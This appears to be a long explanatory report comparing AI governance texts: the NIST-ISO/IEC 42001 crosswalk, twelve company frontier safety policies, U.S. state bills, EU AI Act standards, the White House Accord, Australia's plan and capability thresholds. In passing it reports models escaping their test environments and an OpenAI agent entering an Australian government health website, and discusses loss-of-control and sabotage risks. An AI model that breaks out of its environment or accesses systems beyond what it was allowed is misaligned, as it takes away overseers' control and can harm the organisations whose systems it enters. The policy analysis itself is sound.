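Because the standards share a cycle, matching their clauses is natural. NIST hosts a crosswalk from its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider. Each row pairs one of the framework's 72 subcategories, which are short descriptions of something an organisation should have in place, with clauses from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Four rows show how much the quality of the matches varies.

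| NIST subcategory | What should be in place | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | A way to decide how much risk management is needed, given the organisation's risk tolerance | Risk assessment (6.1.2); risk treatment (6.1.3); a general clause (6.1.1) |
| Govern 1.5 | Planned monitoring and periodic review of risk management, with clear roles and a chosen frequency | Risk assessment (8.2); risk treatment (8.3); impact assessment (8.4) |
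| Govern 1.7 | A safe way to decommission AI systems | Operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6) |
| Manage 2.4 | A way to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use | Responsible design and development (B.6.1.3); technical documentation (B.6.2.7); documentation and information for users (B.8.2); intended use (B.9.4) |

The match for Govern 1.3 is sensible, because an organisation that assesses its risks and plans how to treat them has to decide how much effort each risk deserves. The reverse doesn't hold, since an organisation could decide how much assessment it needs without assessing anything.

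Govern 1.5 is a weaker match. It covers reviewing the process and defining roles, but the crosswalk pairs it with three clauses about carrying out assessments and treatments. The ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on roles (5.3) and management review (9.3) look closer, but the crosswalk pairs them with other rows. Govern 1.5 also lets the organisation decide how often to review, so a company that chose to review every five years would satisfy it.

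The last two rows matter most for safety, but their matches are the loosest. None of the clause titles beside them mentions retiring a system or switching it off. The clauses themselves may cover this, but the crosswalk doesn't show whether they do.

Each of the 72 NIST rows in the crosswalk lists at least one ISO clause, so presence coding would show complete overlap between the two documents. The crosswalk also contains small errors, such as labeling clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another.

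A match in such a table shows that someone who knew both texts thought the clauses were related. A compliance team can use it to look for existing records to reuse before writing new ones. The match doesn't show that an organisation meeting one clause also meets the other, or which clause is stricter. NIST warns that by listing a crosswalk it doesn't endorse the other document or imply that either document fully covers the other.

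NIST lists crosswalks to many other documents. A 2023 crosswalk maps NIST's general framework to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's government, and a 2025 crosswalk does the same for NIST's supplement on generative AI. A revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 replaced the January 2023 version in August 2025. The crosswalk to Japan's AI guidelines for business has two parts, one on terminology from April 2024 and one on concepts from September 2024. South Korea has also produced a crosswalk for its guidebook on trustworthy AI.

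The many documents matched to one framework don't necessarily match each other, because the matches are loose. For example, the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk matches the clause on operation and monitoring to both the NIST row on decommissioning and the row on collecting feedback from people outside the development team (Map 5.2). Shutting down a system and collecting feedback are different requirements.

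### Company safety frameworks beside the risk standards

The documents compared so far were not written for frontier AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) examines how the general standards relate to the policies of companies that build frontier AI. The research memo, published through an Oxford University institute in October 2025, covers the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers chose these five because they were among the longest established.

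The second group consists of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to safety in standards (ISO/IEC Guide 51), and the risk standard for medical devices (ISO 14971). The comparison goes through the risk cycle stage by stage and describes what each group of documents contains. It is a close reading without counts, so its findings are mostly worded as "most frameworks" or "some frameworks".

The company frameworks are similar in outline to the standards. They make particular people or groups responsible for risk, compare test results with limits set in advance, link the outcome to safeguards and provide for later revision. Some resemblances are more specific. Microsoft evaluates risk both before and after it applies safeguards, as Guide 51 recommends, and Meta considers the risk that remains after safeguards when it decides on release.

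The standards cover the reasoning that connects these steps more thoroughly than the company frameworks do. Under the standards, an organisation should define risk, search widely for possible sources of harm, and justify the limits it sets. The company frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and seldom explain the limits they set. They also tend to leave unclear how a capability test result translates into a likelihood and severity of harm.

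Aviation has an explicit limit on catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No company framework in the comparison had a general limit of that kind, and there may be good reasons, since nobody has a billion hours of data on frontier models.

The frameworks contain measures that the standards lack or rarely mention. Some companies run quick preliminary tests that trigger a fuller evaluation if a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability. Some provide for outside testing or for reporting serious incidents. The frameworks also list safeguards specific to AI, such as filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, a long time in this field.

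The gap on incidents may be smaller than it looks. Ziosi and colleagues left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers management in general, but the crosswalk shows that the standard has clauses on communicating incidents and reporting concerns. A company that followed ISO/IEC 42001 as well as the risk standards would therefore have some guidance on both.

The memo also compares published texts, and it acknowledges that companies may do more internally than they disclose. The same caution applies to the standards, since a company can cite ISO 31000 without outsiders knowing how well it follows it. Even so, the finding that the limits lack published reasons is hard to dismiss, because outsiders can't assess reasons that a company doesn't publish.

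### Why an ISO certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act

A company can hire an auditor to certify that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate may reassure customers, but it doesn't establish that the company complies with the EU's AI Act.

Part of the reason is that the Act gives special legal status to harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission explains that it then checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such reference under the Act.

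ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act also have different aims. The standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. The Act's main technical requirements apply to each high-risk system. A company could therefore be certified to the standard and still accept a risk that the Act doesn't allow.

EN 18286, the European standard on the same subject, starts from the law instead. It specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems, and Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the draft means compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 system is still a useful start. BSI, the British standards body, says in *BS EN 18286:2026* that companies that already have such a system can use a mapping between it and their obligations under the EU AI Act.

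### European standards in late 2026

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and the Commission published its reference that autumn. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard has applied since 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

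Article 17 sets out only one of the duties of providers of high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves, and the standards for these are less advanced. In May 2026 the standards bodies sent out drafts on risk management and on cybersecurity for comment (the enquiry stage). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

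The July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as a reason. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension if the remaining standards are late again.

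Under pressure to finish, CEN and CENELEC also decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments on a draft that skips the vote are held for the next version, so a published standard may contain points that participants had already objected to.

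Outsiders have found the process hard to follow. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). But the process included consumer representatives as well as industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

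EN 18286 does not cover the duties most relevant to a frontier developer. It addresses Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, while the duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. A company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows EN 18286 could still have to show the AI Office separately how it tests its most capable model and protects the model's weights.

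## Which measures recur in frontier AI policies and laws

Documents written for frontier AI name more specific measures than general standards do, so the measures they share are closer to a list of things a developer would actually do. METR counted the measures shared by policies that companies wrote for themselves, and CSIS did the same for laws, bills and voluntary texts meant for the whole industry. Both found a common core, but their results differ sharply on whether developers should ever have to stop.

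### Nine elements in twelve company policies

METR's December 2025 count includes every developer that had published a frontier safety policy by then. Nine are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (whose parent company is American), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. The others are Cohere from Canada, Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. METR looked for nine elements in each policy.

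| Element | What it means | Policies (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on a released model, or on access to it, to prevent dangerous use | 12 | None |
| Accountability | Plans for internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 | None |
| Policy updates | Plans to revise the policy over time | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights | Protection against unauthorised access to the weights | 11 | Naver |
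| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Commitments to stop deploying a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the developer tests its models | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | Commitments to stop developing a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
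| Capability elicitation | Testing designed not to underestimate a model's abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve policies and found them in 89 of 108 cases, or 82%. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. Of the other six, Amazon's policy lacks one element, Magic's two, xAI's three, Naver's and NVIDIA's four each, and Cohere's five.

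The 82% figure overstates the agreement. METR defines two of the three universal elements, accountability and updates, as intentions, and both are about managing the policy. Only the third, deployment safeguards, acts on a model directly. Of the 19 gaps, 18 are in the five elements that determine whether a developer would notice a dangerous ability and what would happen next. xAI's policy, for example, has thresholds but no commitment to elicitation, so the company could find that a model is below a threshold without having promised that its tests would bring out the model's full abilities.

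Conditions for stopping are more common than the table suggests. Of the twelve policies, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development, but only six have both. If METR had counted either condition as meeting a single element, every policy except Cohere's would have met it, for a total of eleven. If it had required both, the total would have been six.

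Totals also hide which elements two policies share. A simple measure of similarity is

overlap = elements in both policies ÷ elements in at least one of them

Cohere's policy has four elements, and NVIDIA's has the same four plus conditions for halting development, so they share four of five elements, or 80%. Cohere and Naver share three of the six elements found in either policy, or 50%. Naver and NVIDIA have five elements each but share only three of seven, or 43%, the lowest overlap of any pair. No pair could have overlapped by less than a third, because three of the nine elements are in every policy.

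The policies also have less in common now that more companies have published them. When METR first made this comparison, in August 2024, it examined three policies and found capability thresholds in all of them. By December 2025, three of the twelve policies had none. The twelve companies are also a selected group, since the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories by then. An element found in all twelve policies was therefore in the published frameworks of 60% of the signatories.

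Policies change faster than anyone recodes them. METR coded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. Anthropic's full score therefore describes an older policy, and someone would have to code the new one before counting Anthropic in a current total.

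### The dangers each policy addresses

Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies overlap by 80%, but their safeguards address different problems. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, while NVIDIA's list includes weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. The following totals come from counting the risks that METR records for each policy.

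| Danger | Policies (of 12) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver; Cohere lists only malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication | 4 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
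| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

Companies agree widely about weapons and hacking, but much less about dangers that come from the model's own behaviour. Half of the policies name automated AI research, in which models could do the work of AI researchers and speed up progress until human oversight could not keep pace. Meta's policy instead treats it as something testers should consider because it might strengthen a model's other abilities.

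Even the rows with eleven policies combine different commitments. Six policies include nuclear and radiological weapons along with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's policy puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate category for further research, while G42's names only biological threats. Anthropic counts as covering cyberattacks, but in version 2.2 of its policy it set no threshold for them and promised further investigation.

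The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of the twelve policies, only Google DeepMind's names all four, if misalignment counts as loss of control. The Code defines loss of control broadly enough to include models that create or improve other models without human direction. Under that definition, policies that cover automated research also count, and the number of policies covering loss of control rises from four to eight.

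The count for manipulation stays at two under either definition. OpenAI and xAI have both signed the Code's safety chapter, but the versions of their policies that METR coded don't list manipulation as a tracked risk. To follow the Code, both companies have to address it elsewhere.

A wider comparison in 2025 was more favourable to the companies. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' public frameworks with the Code's safety and security measures and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. This is compatible with the gaps in the table above, because a company can have the kind of testing procedure the Code requires but never use it to test for manipulation. The comparison covers only what companies have published, so it can show that signing the Code would require few new kinds of measure, but not that the companies already meet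 its standards.

### Nine documents for the whole industry

CSIS compared nine documents as they stood in June 2026. Six are U.S. state bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The other three are the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and the transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

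All nine documents require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce those risks. Security measures appear in eight documents and whistleblower protections in seven. Six clearly require developers to report incidents to the authorities, although with different deadlines. Michigan's bill lets the developer decide whether to report.

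Anthropic's proposal is the document without security measures, and CSIS finds the omission surprising. Yet METR lists Anthropic among the eleven companies whose policies protect model weights. The company evidently asked legislators to require less than it had promised to do itself. So when CSIS's comparison shows that a document omits a measure, that doesn't mean the organization behind it considers the measure unnecessary.

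The nine documents are also not fully independent, since Senator Scott Wiener introduced both Californian texts. One of those never became law, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending in June. Only three of the nine are enacted laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three include security and incident reporting as well as the four universal measures, so the enacted laws have more in common than the full set does. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but New York removed those protections from its bill. Only Illinois requires outside evaluation.

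CSIS counts the Code as requiring publication, although signatories may have to publish only a summary, or nothing at all. Under a stricter matching rule, publication would no longer count as universal, and three measures would appear in all nine documents.

The biggest difference from METR's results is that CSIS found no consensus among the states on prohibiting the release of a model that is too dangerous, whereas eleven of the twelve company policies describe circumstances in which the company would halt development or deployment. New York's legislators removed such a prohibition from an earlier version of the RAISE Act. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

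State legislators have mostly required companies to describe their safeguards and let the companies decide when to stop. A company's promise to stop can still have legal force in California, because large developers there must comply with their own frameworks. But a company that never made such a promise does not break the law by continuing.

The nine elements in METR's count do not include whistleblower protections or a separate entry for incident reports, although both are common in legislation. The two comparisons are therefore best read together, since a measure may be missing from one only because nobody checked for it.

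In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. CSIS found that its section on frontier AI uses the main measures from the state bills. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

### Agreement on procedure, disagreement on scope

CSIS concludes that the documents agree on how to govern a frontier model but differ on which organisations have duties, which models the duties apply to and which harms developers must prevent.

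SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. SB 315 and the Michigan bill cover developers and the outside evaluators who check them, and evaluators could be penalized for failing in their duties. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill apply only to developers. An independent research group that tests models could therefore have legal duties under SB 315 in Illinois but none under SB 53 in California for the same work.

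California's law, Michigan's bill and the European Union's rules all require risk assessments, but they cover different models and so could differ on whether anyone has to assess DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. California's law would not cover R1 because it was trained with too little computing power. Michigan's bill uses spending instead, and applies to a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks these limits were probably chosen with R1 in mind. In Europe, the Commission could bring R1 under the stricter rules by designating it.

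All of the American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, which SB 53 was the first to add. The Code also covers manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If a model could write and target political messages well enough to mislead millions of voters, a signatory of the Code would have to assess that risk. A developer subject only to SB 53 would not, unless the campaign could also lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage in one of the ways the statute lists.

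These differences limit what we can conclude from the four shared measures. The shared duty to assess a model's risks requires only that developers carry out some assessment, so two companies could both fully meet it while running almost none of the same tests.

### Three texts from autumn 2026

Governments and companies have agreed on or announced three prominent texts since CSIS finished its comparison. These texts are useful for checking whether newer policies and laws still share the same core measures.

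On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The accord sets out four layers of checks on frontier models. Each company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

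Two of CSIS's four universal measures are recognisable in the Accord. The companies monitor their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and fix the problems they find. The four layers do not include writing or publishing a safety framework, protecting model weights or reporting incidents to the government. The Accord does include outside evaluation, which California and New York both removed from their bills.

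It also contains a promise, not among METR's nine elements, to ensure that the companies' models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). Infosecurity Magazine links this promise to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. Most frontier requirements concern procedures, but this one concerns a result, so a single break-in could show that a company had failed to meet it. The word "unintended" leaves some room for argument, since the company knows best what it intended.

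Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Accord also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty.

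The commitments became easier to check in December, when the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines. The internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. This puts the teams and evaluators in place a month before the deadline for the controls they are supposed to check. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

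Australia's plan is much closer to the existing laws. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate six obligations for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists them. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
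- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

This list includes all four universal measures, as well as security and incident reporting, so it contains everything that the three enacted American laws share. The last obligation would require a company in Australia to respond to revisions by someone else, whereas the update clauses in company policies let the company decide when and how to revise its own rules.

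Little of the plan is measurable yet. The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability but sets no threshold, and it has not defined a serious risk, an incident or "rapidly". A duty to "allow" evaluation could also require less than the Accord's commitment to find an evaluator, because a company could satisfy it by waiting for someone to ask. A new regulator would enforce the obligations with significant penalties, but the size of those penalties is undecided.

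The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman therefore expects incident notification to be a central part of the law. If so, the incident may lead to wider use of notification requirements, which are among the less common measures in CSIS's comparison.

The Dumfries House Principles were published on 4 December 2026. King Charles III brought AI companies together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises transatlantic discussions, then led confidential talks on the wording. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that people from government and universities also took part. The ten principles include "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and a call for AI to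 be safe, honest and transparent by design.

These are principles in the same sense as the 2019 guidelines, and most don't name a specific action that a company could fail to take. The accompanying text is sometimes more specific. For example, someone affected by a major medical or legal decision involving AI should be able to appeal to a person, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). An inspector could check whether a hospital or court offered such an appeal, but the duty would often fall on the organisation using the AI, not its developer.

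Another passage shows how far general principles have moved since 2019 towards the concerns of frontier documents. It refers to absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), which cites the Guardian. However, it leaves those limits to a future international agreement, so they are still to be negotiated.

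It is not certain who has accepted the principles. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft signatories, while Politis' *Machina Carta* reports that nobody signed a formal document. The organisers' announcement, carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Counting the principles as further support for risk assessment or published frameworks would therefore contradict the organisers' stated aim.

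### Beyond Western bodies

Most of this evidence comes from North America and Europe. Of the two company policies from elsewhere, G42's has all nine of METR's elements and Naver's has five. Both scores fall within the range of the American policies and Cohere's, so they show no sign of a separate regional approach, but two companies are too few to establish much. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were absent from the drafting of the documents it compared.

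Neither METR's twelve policies nor CSIS's nine documents include any from China. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies did release the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. The risks it covers include loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance for people who develop, provide or use many kinds of AI, so it is more like NIST's framework than like SB 53.

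The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, more closely resembles the company policies. It uses "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings, similar to capability thresholds. The two Chinese texts suggest that concern about the most severe risks extends beyond the West. They are weaker evidence of agreement on duties, because neither legally requires developers to publish a framework or report incidents.

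### Measures by document

The table below compares the main frontier documents, using the same coarse matching as CSIS. It leaves out the Dumfries House Principles because they set out values instead of procedures. Adding the White House Accord reduces CSIS's four universal measures to two, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The Accord is the newest text that leading American developers have signed, so the other two measures are not missing because it is an early draft. "Not counted" means that METR has no separate element for the measure.

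| Measure | Company policies (of 12) | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publication of the framework | 12 | Yes | Summary, if necessary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment | 9 set the timing of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
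| Risk mitigation | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security of models or weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Not counted | Optional | Yes, with exceptions | Optional; use must be disclosed | Optional; use must be disclosed | Yes | Company must allow it |
| Incident reports to government | Not counted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Not counted | No | As an example of good practice | Yes | No | No | No |
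| Condition for stopping development or deployment | 11 | Yes | Yes | No general duty | No general duty | No | No |

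## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Nine of the twelve company policies METR counted set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a rule that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must apply certain safeguards. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. At "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

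Such a rule is meant to settle the response before a company has a finished model it wants to sell. This works only if people can tell when a model has met the condition, and if the response stays fixed. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but it changed this response in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, lists what Anthropic plans to do itself at each threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

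### What a threshold can measure

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A model could meet a threshold such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help" even if nobody outside the laboratory ever uses it.

Thresholds based on added harm compare a world with the model to a world without it. If criminals can already do the same damage with free software, a model that helps them do it adds little harm. How much harm a model adds therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures its own against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

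Fixing the comparison at a date matters because developers that compared their models with whatever their competitors were selling could each find that their own model added almost no danger. All of them would then stay below their thresholds while the total danger rose.

Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer accepts, usually after it has applied safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set numerical limits for severity alone, at 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The likelihood only has to be "foreseeable and material", so two developers could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of 50 deaths counts.

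Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore meet California's definition of a catastrophe but probably not Anthropic's. The company handles the statutory definition in a separate document.

The American and European rules use compute thresholds to decide which developers they cover. These thresholds are the easiest to apply because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, without testing anything. But they don't show whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

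Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on how people use a model. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives wide access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could meet this threshold when it helps train its successor but not when it summarises emails.

### How three companies word their thresholds

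The table paraphrases the biological and cyber thresholds in the frameworks of Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025). The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares all three companies. "Uplift" means the help a model gives beyond what someone could manage without it.

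| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biology, upper level | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production process without human intervention | None |
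| Cyber, lower level | None | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber, upper level | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | None |

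At the lower biological level, the companies agree that a model should not give people who lack expertise the means to make a known weapon, but they describe those people differently. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to technical background, while Google DeepMind refers to resources. A rich group with no scientists would count as novices under OpenAI's description but might have too much money to fit Google DeepMind's.

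The companies' definitions of the upper biological level have less in common, and Anthropic has already had to rewrite its own. In April 2026, its threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. In its safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 that month, Anthropic conceded that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic (2026) did so in May, explaining that the new threshold more closely tracks the threat it is worried about.

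The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version of Anthropic's threshold considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. Anthropic had a good reason to change the threshold, because one that many ordinary models have crossed cannot identify the dangerous ones. But changing it after finding that models had crossed it also looks convenient. Anthropic does publish the old versions, so outsiders can compare them with the new one.

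None of these thresholds includes a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

### What the Code and SB 53 require of a threshold

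The EU Code of Practice gives companies more direction than California does. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "measurable" tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or estimates of risk.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and allows more than one tier. The developer sets the thresholds itself. It could rely entirely on its own experts' judgement, provided it said so and followed the procedure it described.

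Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a biological or cyber threshold, so two companies can comply with both and still set different ones. Requiring thresholds to be measurable doesn't remove that freedom. For example, OpenAI could make "reasonably hardened targets" measurable by choosing a particular test network, but an easier network would put more models over the threshold. The AI Office can question that choice under the Code, while SB 53's threshold clause gives no outsider a comparable role.

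### One ability, different results

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which company developed it. In tests of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and set up a restricted access programme. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

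Anthropic still limited access to Claude Mythos. It gave the model to a group of organisations that secure critical software, and its generally available models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In practice, both companies restricted dangerous cyber abilities, but only OpenAI had said in advance what would make it do so. Anthropic could relax its restrictions without breaching a cyber threshold.

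A model can also meet OpenAI's cyber threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. If a company built an expert hacking model and let only five trusted employees use it, the model would meet OpenAI's threshold immediately. It might never meet Google DeepMind's, because their use of it would probably add very little expected harm.

Companies with similarly worded thresholds can also differ in how they handle uncertainty. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Anthropic likewise declared its lower biological threshold crossed for Claude Opus 4 as a provisional precaution. A company that waited for proof could classify a similar model as below a similar threshold.

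### Whether Anthropic "covers" cyberattacks

Anthropic's cyber category is hard to code as either present or absent. METR counted version 2.2 of the company's policy as covering cyberattacks, although the policy set no threshold for them. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues reported that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The two findings are compatible because METR's list records which threats a policy discusses, whether or not the policy sets thresholds for them.

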